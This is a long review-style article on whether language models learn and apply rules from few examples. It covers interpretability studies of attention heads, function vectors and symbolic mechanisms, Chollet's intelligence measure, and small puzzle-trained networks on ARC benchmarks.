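The altered-rule test is strictest when correct answers resemble nothing in ordinary text. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages in words to five model configurations, with no sample output. The phrase "stochastic parrots", from a 2021 paper by the linguist Emily Bender and co-authors, has come to stand for the claim that language models only recombine surface patterns, such as which words tend to follow which. A model that did only that should fail when the instructions require text that breaks those patterns.

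In one experiment, GPT-4o saw a list of letter pairs that are rare in English. When the instructions asked for an ordinary English story, the rare pairs made up a median of 0.2% of the letter pairs in its text. When the instructions described the pairs as the building blocks of a new language and asked for a story in that language, the median was 57%. If the model had simply echoed its prompt, the list would have had the same effect under both sets of instructions.

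In a harder task, the models had to translate sentences about family relationships into a code made mostly of digits and punctuation, following about 17 rules at once. The correct answer shared no characters with the prompt, so copying could not help. The Qwen model with its reasoning switched on came closest. Its median similarity to the correct answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it occasionally got the answer exactly right. GPT-4o's median was 0.06, and two other models had a median of zero.

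This is good evidence against the claim that word-to-word statistics explain everything these models do, since a single model that follows such rules is enough to refute it. It is weaker evidence about rule learning, because the models were given the rules and only had to follow them, as if someone had told them to add one to every count in Look-and-Say and then asked what comes after 4221. Zimmerman and colleagues also stress that the models still relied heavily on familiar surface patterns and did much worse when they had to use digits and punctuation in unfamiliar ways.

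### Stating a rule and applying it

Following a stated rule, stating a rule and answering from examples are partly separate abilities. Liu, Neubig and Andreas (2024), in *An Incomplete Loop*, measured all three. In one task, a model saw five pairs of numbers from a hidden function of the form y = ax + b and had to give y for a new x. GPT-4 Turbo answered 30% of these correctly from the examples and 96% when told the function. When it could propose several functions and choose among them, it nearly always chose the right one, so it could state rules that it often couldn't apply straight from the examples. GPT-3.5's success at choosing the right function was unrelated to its success at answering from the examples.

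For instance, the examples for one of their functions included 4 → 67 and 9 → 167, and the question was what 15 gives. Going from 4 to 9 adds 100 in five steps, or 20 a step, so six more steps add 120 and the answer is 287. A solver who reasons this way gets the answer without working out that the function is 20x − 13, which would take a further calculation. Conversely, a model might see that the function is 20x − 13 and then get 20 × 15 − 13 wrong, especially if it has to answer without writing anything down first.

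The models in that study are now old, but newer ones still do worse when they have to put a rule into words before applying it. Zhu also tested GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 144 puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, in which the solver works out how an unfamiliar language behaves from a few translated phrases. Answering directly, they got 58% and 65% right. Accuracy fell to 25% and 33% when Zhu had each model write down its rule, revise it if it failed on the examples, and pass it to a separate call that applied it. Hourglass recovered much of the loss, with 47% and 63%. Zhu attributes the drop partly to details that are lost when a model puts its rule into words.

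The stated rule may also not be the one that produced the answer. Beger and colleagues found that the two nearly always agree, but this is only limited reassurance because different rules often give the same answer. A model whose stated rule is to count runs, but which actually counts each digit's total, would still turn 446988 into 24161928. Wrong answers are better evidence, because if they are the ones the stated rule predicts, the rule probably had something to do with them. Beger and colleagues did find agreement on wrong grids as well as right ones. A more direct test would be to edit the rule after the model has written it, for instance by adding "and increase every count by one". If the answer stays the same, the stated rule played no part in producing it.

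People can't always state the rules they follow either. English speakers pronounce the plural ending differently in "cats", "dogs" and "horses", and get it right even for a word they have just heard for the first time, but few could explain what decides the pronunciation. Zimmerman and colleagues note that children learn many such rules with varying degrees of conscious access to them. Liu, Neubig and Andreas give the example of a cook who has run out of olive oil and uses butter, without ever having thought about what the oil was for. Some of the missing and unclear rules in the ConceptARC data presumably came from people who could solve a puzzle but not describe its rule. We still say that English speakers have the plural rule, and it seems fair to treat a model the same way if it gets strings like 446944 right but describes its rule badly.

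## Whether a rule can be found inside the network

Since a model's answers and its stated rules can both be misleading, researchers also look at the numbers a network computes as it works. They can do this with any *open-weight* model, meaning one whose developer has published its weights. Recording the numbers, as Mondorf and colleagues did, shows only correlations. To find out what causes an answer, researchers change some of the numbers and see whether the answer changes.

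### Attention heads and patching

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token (a piece of text) in its input, and every layer updates these lists. *Attention heads* are the parts that move information from one token to another. Google's Gemma 2-2B, a small language model, has 26 layers with eight heads each, or 208 in total.

A head calculates three short lists from each token, called a query, a key and a value. To update token i, it multiplies i's query by the key of each token j up to that point, and turns the results into weights that add up to 1:

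weight(i, j) = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ)

It then multiplies each token's value by its weight, sums the results, and adds the total to token i's list. The queries and keys determine which tokens the information comes from, and the values determine its content.

*Activation patching* tests what a head contributes by copying its output from one run of the model into another. Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, illustrate it with opposites. One prompt pairs hot with cold and big with small, then asks what goes with clean. A scrambled prompt pairs house with cold and eagle with small, so nothing in it points to "dirty". The researcher saves a head's output from the first prompt, inserts it while the model reads the scrambled one, and measures

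effect = P(dirty, with the inserted output) − P(dirty, without it)

If the probability of "dirty" rises, the head's output carried information about the task. Repeating this for every head usually identifies a few that matter. A related method, *ablation*, disables heads to see whether the model can still do the task without them.

### From copying to carrying a task

The first mechanism that researchers linked to in-context learning was a form of copying. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied pairs of attention heads that continue repeated text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", such a pair makes "sat" more likely. The first head adds to each token information about the token before it, so the list of numbers for "sat" includes information about "cat". The second, the *induction head*, matches the latest "cat" to that information and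 copies "sat". This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones, so the heads are not using a memorised table of phrases.

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning. In the transformers they tracked during training, these heads formed when in-context learning suddenly improved. The researchers rated their evidence as strong for small models but only medium and correlational for large ones.

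They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is different from learning a task from a few examples. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested 12 models on tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion weights, disabling induction heads did about as little harm as disabling random heads, as long as another group, called function vector heads, was left intact. Disabling the function vector heads lowered accuracy substantially. Many of them had been induction heads earlier in training, but none had later become induction heads.

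Copying would not be enough for Look-and-Say in any case, because the term after 111221 is 312211 and the first five terms contain no 3.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models examples of simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's opposite, and used patching to find the attention heads with the largest effects on the models' answers. They averaged each of these heads' outputs over many prompts for the same task and added the averages together. The result, a *function vector*, is a single list of numbers that represents the task.

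When Todd and colleagues added this vector to a model's activity as it read a question with no examples, the model often performed the task. Average accuracy on six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the largest Llama 2 model. These figures count only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word x, it usually means" with the opposite of x, but with the vector for opposites it did so 68% of the time. Adding the vector in the last layers had little effect, so it probably starts a computation in later layers rather than carrying out the task itself.

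A function vector also carries information about the prompt format, as well as the task. Opiełka and colleagues found that vectors for the same relation were nearly unrelated when extracted from prompts in different formats. In one test, a Llama model read the word "salty" after a mixture of opposites and French translations, and on its own it tended to translate. A vector taken from English examples of opposites raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector taken from multiple-choice examples of opposites raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the multiple-choice answers had started with a bracket.

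The researchers then looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, whatever the format. These were almost entirely different heads. Vectors built from them raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points regardless of the format of the examples, but across all the tests they usually had less influence when the formats matched. The models therefore contained a fairly abstract representation of "opposite", but it was not the main cause of their answers.

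### Three stages for ABA

A model can learn about opposites and capitals from its training text. For a rule without such content, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used the ABA and ABB patterns from Marcus's infant study, with random English words in place of syllables. Each prompt gave two complete examples and an unfinished one. An ABA prompt might read:

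- lamp, tree, lamp
- fork, rain, fork
- shoe, cloud, ?

The open model Llama 3 70B got 95% of these right. Yang and colleagues found three groups of heads that seem to do the work, in successively later layers:

1. *Symbol abstraction heads* act on the last word of each complete example. At the second "lamp", they give most weight to the first "lamp" because the words match. What they copy is mainly the matching word's position, first in the example, and not the word itself. In an ABB example they would copy "second". The result works like a variable, A or B.
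2. *Symbolic induction heads* act at the end of the prompt. They give most weight to the last words of the complete examples, both of which now carry A, and so predict that A comes next.
3. *Retrieval heads* find the word in the unfinished example that fills the role of A, which is "shoe", and copy it.

Patching can separate the variable from the word. Suppose the researchers swap the first two words on each line:

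- tree, lamp, lamp
- rain, fork, fork
- cloud, shoe, ?

The rule is now ABB, but "shoe" is still the right answer, and each example still ends in the same word as before. The researchers copied the outputs of particular heads from one prompt into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted from "shoe" to "cloud". With the heads in the first two groups, it shifted towards "cloud", which is wrong for both prompts, so the copied activity cannot simply have been the other prompt's answer. The shift makes sense only if the heads carried something like "the last word repeats the second one", which gives "cloud" when applied to "shoe, cloud".

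Disabling the most important heads in any one group quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. When the researchers instead disabled the least involved heads in the same layers, they had to disable almost all the heads in the model to get the same result. The symbolic induction heads were largely the same heads that produce function vectors (the two scores had a correlation of 0.82) but overlapped little with ordinary induction heads (a correlation of 0.13).

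This is about the most direct evidence of grade 4 so far, though the variables were not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two groups retained traces of the particular words, which Yang and colleagues suggest may explain why models reason better about some subjects than others. The patching used only 20 prompts, all of which the model had answered correctly, so it doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

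### Selecting a rule or building one

Llama 3 70B needs only two examples, so it is a poor choice for studying what each additional example adds. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) looked for the same three stages in smaller models that learn more slowly. Gemma 2-2B got 17% right with one ABA example and needed ten to reach 99%.

Wessel found all three stages with a single example. In Gemma, mostly the same heads ranked highest in each group as the number of examples grew, but their effects grew by up to eight times. The pattern was similar in Llama 3.1-8B, but in Qwen 3-4B the leading heads changed places more often.

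Wessel then saved the outputs of these heads from a prompt with ten examples and inserted them into prompts with one example or none.

| Model and rule | One example | One example, patched | No examples | No examples, patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2-2B, ABA | 17% | 88% | 1% | 56% |
| Gemma 2-2B, ABB | 57% | 93% | 8% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABA | 60% | 95% | 3% | 72% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, ABB | 67% | 98% | 1% | 85% |
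| Qwen 3-4B, ABA | 27% | 96% | 0% | 44% |
| Qwen 3-4B, ABB | 55% | 97% | 3% | 85% |

Low scores with no examples are expected, since a prompt that says only "shoe, cloud" has no rule to follow. Even so, patching 16 of Gemma's 208 heads usually made the model complete the pattern, and the same two words produced "shoe" or "cloud" depending on which rule the ten examples had followed.

These results suggest that the examples mostly select a rule the model can already apply. In one sense this is trivial, because the weights don't change while a model reads a prompt, so it must already be capable of whatever it does. But Wessel considered whether more examples bring in new heads or change the model's method, and found instead that the same few heads respond more strongly. The later examples also add little information. Two examples with different words already rule out "always end in lamp", yet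 Gemma's accuracy kept rising well beyond two examples. This fits loosely with the Bayesian account of in-context learning, in which further examples increase the learner's confidence in a rule it was already considering.

Part of the gain with no examples may simply have come from copying the answer, because the retrieval heads carry the answer word and the ten-example prompt ended in the same two words as the prompt that received the patch. Wessel argues against this explanation because patching the retrieval heads alone raised Gemma's ABA score to only 18%. But in the other five rows of the table, patching only the retrieval heads gave a higher score than patching only the symbolic induction heads, which carry the rule.

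Two of Wessel's other tests avoid this problem. When the ten examples and their unfinished pattern used entirely different words, patching Llama's symbolic induction heads still raised its ABA score with no examples from 3% to 39%. Wessel also built a function vector for each rule by averaging over many prompts, which should cancel out any particular word. Adding the ABA vector raised Gemma's score with no examples from 1% to 86%, but only to 13% when Wessel also disabled the retrieval heads. The three-stage account predicts this drop, since a model that has selected the rule still has to retrieve the word. However, Wessel had to multiply the vector by 25 to get this result, and at its natural strength it raised the score to only 2%. So the model can clearly respond to such a signal, but the intervention only crudely imitates what ten examples do.

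This fits Gibson and colleagues' point that recalling a rule takes fewer examples than inferring one. ABA and ABB are an easy case, because a language model has probably read a lot of text in which a word or name recurs after a different one.

### Where the variables come from

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB patterns to see when they develop variables. For each network, they calculated the average difference between its activity on ABA and ABB examples. They added this difference to the network's activity at the last word of the example and counted how often the network switched to the other rule's answer.

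The result depended on the variety of the training data. With a vocabulary of 100 words, the networks completed new patterns correctly but switched only 5% of the time, so they were probably using some other method. With 500 words or more, they switched almost every time. Increasing the number of rules from two to ten raised the rate with 100 words from 5% to 95%. Networks with small vocabularies also developed variables if training continued long after they had reached high accuracy.

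In another experiment, each word appeared only as A or only as B throughout training. Networks with a vocabulary of 100 words did well on patterns that kept these roles and failed when Li and Webb reversed them. They had learned a shortcut because each word's role never varied in training, much like the last digit in Marcus's copying experiment. Networks with a vocabulary of 10,000 words also passed the reversed test.

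The design of the network mattered much less. A plain network without attention switched rules every time, although it took about twice as long to train. This counts against the idea that symbols have to be built into a network, at least for these rules. It does not directly address Marcus's result, because his network failed on an input value that was absent from its training, while the words in these tests came from the training vocabulary.

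These networks had only the first of Yang and colleagues' three stages. The transformers kept the two words of the unfinished pattern in separate parts of their activity, then rotated that activity according to the rule, which moved the right word to where the output layer would read it. This process took the place of symbolic induction and retrieval heads. Two networks can therefore follow the same rule by different mechanisms, so failing to find a known circuit in a network does not show that it lacks the rule.

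### Rules with two steps

In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) traced a rule that is more complex than repeating a word. The rule is to add two numbers and then add one. The prompt gives 1+1=3 and 2+2=5, and the model has to complete 3+3, where the rule gives 7. Gemma 2 9B got 86% of such problems right with 16 examples.

When given examples such as 1+1=3, the model appears to work out the ordinary answer to each one first. One group of attention heads then detects the mismatch between 2 and 3, and later heads carry it to the new problem and add it to the ordinary answer. When Ye and colleagues replaced the outputs of six of these later heads with their outputs from ordinary addition problems, the model always gave the ordinary sum, so its accuracy on the altered rule fell from 86% to zero. Replacing six random heads made little difference. Each later head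 made only part of the change needed to add one. For example, one raised the score of the number above the ordinary answer, and another lowered the score of the number below it.

The model used the same mechanism for related tasks, including addition in base eight and a cipher that shifts letters along the alphabet. A model might handle the altered rules that researchers use to detect recitation in this way too. In the version of Look-and-Say that adds one to every count, for example, it could produce the familiar counts and then correct them. But such a model already has the main rule and only needs to learn a small change. Finding two unfamiliar steps at once is harder, and Ye and colleagues did not test that.

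Some rules may be too complex for a single function vector. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that such a vector acts like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. One example can be enough to indicate "give the opposite", but it can't specify a rule with many independent parts. Their theory predicted that single vectors would fail on such rules, and tests on language models confirmed it. *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025) reports a similar result for rules about ordering. In one task, the vectors for the more complex prompts did not form separate clusters in a two-dimensional plot, although such plots can distort distances.

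Neither result limits what a whole model can do, since a model can use several signals at once. For Look-and-Say, a single vector might cause a model to read out the runs if the model can already do so, but the vector is unlikely to contain the procedure.

### When the rule changes

Learning a rule should also let a learner revise many answers after a single mistake. Zeng and Wang (2026) tested this in people and language models in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*. Participants chose left or right for each of four nonsense words, such as "baf" and "teq", and saw whether the choice earned money. At unannounced moments, every correct answer reversed. A participant who realised that everything had flipped could correct the other three answers after one error, while one who had learned each word separately would have to relearn all four.

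Zeng and Wang classed a session as showing inference if accuracy on the first trial after that error was above chance. In those sessions, people were right more than 90% of the time on that trial and models about 80%. The jump in accuracy is partly a product of the sorting, since the researchers picked the sessions for doing well on that trial. The frequency of such sessions is more informative. Models had them less often than people did, and larger open-weight models had them more often than smaller ones.

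The researchers also compared the models' activity in the two kinds of session. When a model showed inference, reversing the mapping tended to change its activity in the same way for every word. A simple classifier trained to detect the current mapping under some conditions could then detect it under others. Zeng and Wang found this structure mostly in the middle and higher layers, while lower layers mainly represented which word was present. They compare it to recordings other researchers made in the human hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory. When they trained the higher layers of models to have more of this structure, sessions with inference became 2.7 times as common.

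That intervention is better evidence than the resemblance to the brain, because it suggests that the arrangement helps to produce the behaviour. But the task has only two mappings, one the reverse of the other, and the learner just has to notice which applies. As in Wessel's experiments, this is closer to selecting a rule than to discovering one.

Other evidence shows that the same network can answer both by learned similarity and by applying a rule. Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, studied questions about order. Most people know immediately that windmills are larger than toasters. But if they hear that Leo is taller than Max, Max is taller than Owen, and Owen is taller than Zoe, they have to link the statements to compare Leo with Zoe. The researchers call the quick method *geometric*, because it relies on internal representations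 already arranged by size, and the step-by-step method *algebraic*.

The two methods should produce opposite patterns of error. Items far apart in a learned order are easier to compare, whereas a chain of new statements is harder to reason through the longer it gets. Forty people showed both patterns, and so did 15 of the 18 language models tested. In one of the models, Qwen3-32B, erasing the direction in its activity that encoded a familiar ranking made it worse at comparing familiar items, but not at reasoning through new statements. Disabling 32 attention heads that read the relevant statements had roughly the opposite effect.

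So the same model can both fit patterns and follow rules, depending on the question. The algebraic method also depended on writing out intermediate steps, so the model applied the rule partly in its text and not only in its internal activity.

### Looking for Look-and-Say

No published study seems to trace Look-and-Say inside a network. Zadrozny judged networks by their answers alone. Researchers could still adapt the patching method to this task, at least for a model that can do it and reads each digit as a separate token.

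The correct descriptions of the strings 2111 and 2211 are 1231 and 2221. If the network keeps a running count, its activity at the last digit should include a count of three for the first string and two for the second. Copying that activity from 2111 into 2211 should then make the network write 2231, which is wrong for both strings, as "cloud" was for both prompts in the ABA experiment.

A second test could show whether the network counts the digits in each run or the total number of times each digit appears. The string 1211 ends in a run of two 1s but contains three 1s in total. Copying the network's activity at the last digit of 1211 into the last digit of 2211 should leave the answer at 2221 if the network counts within runs, but change it to 2231 if it counts totals.

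A negative result would be hard to interpret, because a network might not count as it reads. It could instead find each run only when it is about to write the description, or use a method that nobody has thought of. A positive result would be evidence only about the counting, and only for the strings tested. Researchers would still need to find out how the network detects the end of a run and starts the next one, and whether the same mechanism works on a run of seven.

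The evidence for internal rules comes from open models, most of them much smaller than the closed commercial systems with the highest scores on ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders can't patch the closed systems, and the games those systems solve require far more complicated rules than ABA. The systems also write notes, programs and long chains of reasoning, so researchers would have to examine that text as well as the network.

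## How much earlier experience a few-shot learner may use

Wessel's experiments suggest that a model can pick up the ABA rule from a few examples because it has already learned the rule from a vast amount of training text and only has to select it. Critics object that this is not learning from a handful of examples, since most of the learning happened beforehand.

Examples always fit more than one rule, so a learner must also rely on its design or earlier experience to choose among them. Researchers disagree about how much it may rely on these and still count as a few-shot learner.

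### Buying skill

François Chollet gave the best-known version of the objection in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which also introduced the first ARC puzzles. He argues that developers can improve a system's skill at a known task by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data, without necessarily making the system better at learning anything new.

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue is his example of built-in knowledge. For training data, he imagines a program that stores every situation with the right action, and handles a new situation by looking up the most similar one. With unlimited practice, this program could master any video game. Storing more situations doesn't change how far it generalises, which depends only on how it measures similarity. The nine-entry table that continues Look-and-Say for ever is a small version of such a program.

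Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players, but within days of OpenAI letting the public play against it, players below champion level found reliable ways to win.

He therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skill, given what the learner started with and how much practice it had. He offers this as a useful definition, not the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his proposal, doubts that intelligence is only this efficiency but accepts that the efficiency is a manifestation of it.

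In simplified form, Chollet's measure for a single task is

score = skill × generalisation / (priors + experience)

The last three terms are fractions of the length, in bits, of the shortest program that solves the task:

- *Priors* are the share of that program that the learner had before it saw any examples.
- *Experience* is the share that the examples supply. If the learner fails to absorb something the first time, it counts again when it is repeated.
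- *Generalisation* is the share still missing from the learner's starting knowledge and the simplest program that fits the examples, taken together.

The full measure averages this over many tasks and gives more weight to the ones people care about.

Suppose a puzzle's shortest solution takes 60 bits and three learners all eventually solve it, so each has a skill of 1. The figures here are invented.

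| Learner | Bits at the start | Bits from examples | Priors | Experience | Generalisation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick beginner | 10 | 50 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Slow beginner | 10 | 250 | 0.17 | 4.17 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Well-prepared learner | 55 | 5 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The slow beginner needs to see everything five times. The well-prepared learner needs the fewest examples, so it would look like the best few-shot learner in a test, but it gets the lowest score because it had so little to work out.

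A language model could resemble either of the bottom two rows. It is the well-prepared learner if its training on text counts as something it started with, and probably the slow beginner if that training counts as experience. But the measure counts only relevant information, so having read millions of pages about cooking and football adds almost nothing to a model's total when it solves a grid puzzle. Even for a model trained on trillions of words, the total depends on how much of the rule those words contained.

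Nobody can calculate that, since no general method finds the shortest program for a task. Oddly, the formula also sets generalisation, and therefore the score, to zero when the simplest program that fits the examples is already the right one. With the invented program lengths used earlier for Look-and-Say, this happens once a solver has seen six terms. Someone who found the rule at that point would score zero, although many people find it difficult to work out.

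### Counting what came before

Counting words gives a cruder but feasible comparison. Meta trained its Llama 3 models, released in 2024, on about 15 trillion tokens, or roughly 11 trillion words. That is 100,000 to 1 million times as many as Griffiths and colleagues think a person needs to learn a language. Reading that many words at 250 a minute, without stopping, would take about 84,000 years.

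One reply is that people also inherit knowledge from evolution. Chollet accepts that people are born with the expectations about objects, goals, small numbers and space that ARC puzzles assume. But he argues that evolution passes on information very slowly, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time, so people can't have inherited much that other primates lack. The size of the genome sets a rough upper limit on inherited information. Its three billion letters hold less than a gigabyte, most of it unrelated to the brain, while a fairly small language model with 8 billion weights takes up about 16 gigabytes. Still, a little information can help a great deal if it is the right kind, such as the expectation that the world consists of objects.

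Another reply is that a child also sees, hears and touches things. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has popularised a rough calculation for vision. By age four, a child has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about one byte a second, the child's eyes have delivered around 10¹⁴ bytes, about twice the size of Llama 3's training text. This removes most of the apparent gap, but bytes are a poor measure of useful experience. A child looking at a wall receives much the same input from one second to the next, and children born blind learn to talk and reason with far less input.

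Defenders of language models can also point out that *pretraining*, the long first stage of training, prepares a model for every later task. If a model went on to do a billion different tasks, its 15 trillion tokens of pretraining would come to 15,000 per task, which a person could read in about 45 minutes. People's schooling can be divided among their later tasks in the same way. The argument is sound when the later tasks differ from the training, but if developers train a model on millions of invented grid puzzles, those puzzles mostly prepare it for one kind of test.

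The blogger mvakde suspects that this explains much of the progress on ARC. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, mvakde argues that models that had learned to reason in general should have done well on ARC-AGI-2 once they did well on ARC-AGI-1, but their scores collapsed when the new version appeared. The collapse suggests that the skill was narrow at the time. It is weaker evidence about later models, because ARC-AGI-2 was also harder for people and models have since done well on the games of ARC-AGI-3, which look nothing like the grid puzzles.

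### Training at test time

Some developers try to do without pretraining on text and train small networks on puzzles alone. Most of these networks rely on *test-time training*. A puzzle's examples come with their answers, so a network can train on them instead of only reading them. *Pretraining and Test-Time Training Budgets Matter for ARC* (2026) describes one form of the procedure:

1. The developers train a network on many puzzles and save its weights.
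2. For each new puzzle, a program loads those weights and trains the network further on the puzzle's own examples, including altered copies of them.
3. The network answers altered copies of the test grid as well. The program reverses each alteration and combines the answers.
4. The program goes back to the saved weights before the next puzzle.

This falls between the two ways of learning described at the start. The learner gets only the puzzle's examples, usually about three, but it updates its weights on them.

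*arc tiny transformer models* is a collection of small networks trained only on puzzles. One of them, with 50 million weights, solved 9% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles when it gave a single plain answer, and 47.75% with test-time training and 128 candidate answers from altered copies of the puzzles. Its earlier training covered about three billion puzzle tokens, many times the number of words a person needs to learn a language.

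The altered copies make "about three examples" a misleading description. Rotating or reflecting a grid gives eight versions, and nine of the ten colours can be shuffled in 362,880 ways for each version, so one example can become almost three million. The copies contain no new observations, but the network learns from them that rules work the same way whatever the colours and orientation, which is prior knowledge from the developer.

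The same trick would fail on Look-and-Say. One of its examples turns 1211 into 111221. Swapping the digits 1 and 2 produces a false example, in which 2122 becomes 222112 instead of 121122. The swap fails because digits in Look-and-Say also serve as counts, whereas colours in ARC puzzles are usually interchangeable.

### Networks that trained only on puzzles

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was the first of these networks to attract wide attention. Its developers, Guan Wang and colleagues, reported in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) that it solved difficult puzzles with only 27 million weights and about 1,000 training examples. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles. They attributed these results to a design inspired by the brain, in which a slow module plans and a fast one works out details.

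ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* checked the result on hidden puzzles, where HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers then removed or changed one part at a time to find out what the score depended on.

The two-speed design mattered little, since an ordinary transformer of the same size scored within about five points. A refinement loop, in which the network improves its own draft answer, mattered much more. One round of improvement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled the score. Most of that benefit came from using the loop during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained without the loop, even when both answered in a single pass.

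HRM's training set combined 560 other puzzles with the examples from the 400 evaluation puzzles, but not their test answers. Leaving out the 560 other puzzles lowered the score only from 41% to 31%. ARC Prize concludes that HRM mostly learns each test puzzle's rule from that puzzle's own examples and stores it in the weights.

HRM also isn't given the examples when it answers. It receives the test grid and an identity code for the puzzle, and it learns during training which transformation goes with which code. HRM does learn from few examples, but it can't attempt a puzzle that was absent from its training, so it has to be trained again for each new rule.

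In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) simplified HRM to the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. TRM keeps a draft answer and a set of working notes, and updates both up to 16 times. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, more than many large language models of the time. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) reports 50.0% and 8.3% for a later version, and cites a rival with more layers and longer training that reached 53.8% and 16.0%.

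TRM depends on the same supports as HRM. According to *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025), it got nothing right when it received a blank or wrong puzzle code, and voting over 1,000 altered copies added nearly 11 points. It reached most of its accuracy after the first round of updates. mvakde objects that "7 million weights" leaves out the numbers that store the puzzle codes. mvakde estimates that there are more than 100 million of these and says they make the network "more like a lookup table". The objection is fair if the small size is meant to show that the network can memorise little.

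mvakde's own network is an ordinary transformer without any loop. It trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card, at a cost of 67 cents including the answers, and scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. Much of the score depended on two simple choices. Giving each puzzle its own code and telling the network where each cell lies in the grid were each worth about 20 points. An earlier version, which mvakde describes in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI*, also learned to predict the input grids, and so got more out of the same examples.

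### What other puzzles contribute

mvakde's network trained on all the puzzles at once. When it trained on each puzzle separately, its score fell from 44% to 20%. CompressARC, which also starts from random weights for every puzzle, got 20% too, and ARC Prize guesses that HRM would do about as well under those conditions. So about three examples, plus the assumptions in a network's design and its altered copies, seem to be enough for roughly a fifth of these puzzles. The rest of the score comes from concepts that puzzles share. If dozens of puzzles involve filling enclosed areas, a network can learn from all of them what "enclosed" means and needs the examples in any one puzzle only to tell it which colour to use.

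Some critics of mvakde's method think it unfair to learn from all the test puzzles together, because people meet them one at a time. mvakde partly accepts this. The method isn't cheating, since the network never trains on the test answers, but the network does learn from more than the three examples given for each puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, cites TRM as evidence for test-time training on individual puzzles, but TRM as first published trained on the evaluation puzzles jointly with many others. CompressARC does train on individual puzzles.

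Two papers test whether a network can apply what it has learned to new puzzles. TRM's training takes about 750,000 steps, but the ARC contest's time limit allows only about 15,000 smaller ones. In *Test-time Adaptation of Tiny Recursive Models* (2025), McGovern therefore trained TRM in advance on public puzzles and then adapted it to unseen ones during the contest run. It scored 6.67% on ARC-AGI-2, not far below the original TRM's 8%. *BDH-CQ* (2026) describes a network with 150 million weights that learned from a large collection of ARC-style puzzles and takes the examples of a new puzzle as context. It scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and needed less than one second of computing time per puzzle on a single graphics chip.

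None of these networks comes close to the best systems on ARC-AGI-2, the harder test. Their highest score is 16%, about the same as the 13% AlexNot scored without any network. Frieder's contest system, which uses a language model with 176 billion weights, scored far higher. Much of that gap probably comes from pretraining on text and code, but Frieder's model was also trained further on records of agents at work, so it is unclear from this comparison how much each kind of experience contributed.

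### Time, attempts and cost

A system may consider many more answers than the two it can submit. HRM votes over as many as 1,000 altered copies of a puzzle, and Li and colleagues' network wrote up to 2,048 programs per puzzle. The learning is still few-shot, because checking a candidate rule against the given examples reveals nothing that wasn't already in them, whereas checking an answer against the hidden solution would. It does take a lot of computation, but Chollet treats efficient use of computation separately from efficient use of information.

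The 2026 contest gave each entry 12 hours on four graphics chips for 240 hidden ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, or three minutes per puzzle, which is about as long as people take. In that time, according to *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics*, a model with 27 billion weights can write around 62,000 tokens for each test grid, while a person talking nonstop would say about 450 words. The four chips use nearly 300 watts, compared with about 20 for the human brain.

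Costs in money vary much more. The scores in the table come from different sets of puzzles, so only large differences mean anything.

| System | Test | Score | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| mvakde's transformer | ARC-AGI-1 | 44% | $0.002, with training |
| HRM | ARC-AGI-1 | 32% | $1.48, with training |
| Berman's Python programs (2024) | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.6% | $29 |
| Berman's English instructions (2025) | ARC-AGI-1 | 79.6% | $8.42 |
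| HRM | ARC-AGI-2 | 2% | $1.68, with training |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | ARC-AGI-2 | 37.6% | $2.20 |
| Land's solver | ARC-AGI-2 | 72.9% | $38.99 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | ARC-AGI-2 | 84.6% | $13.62 |

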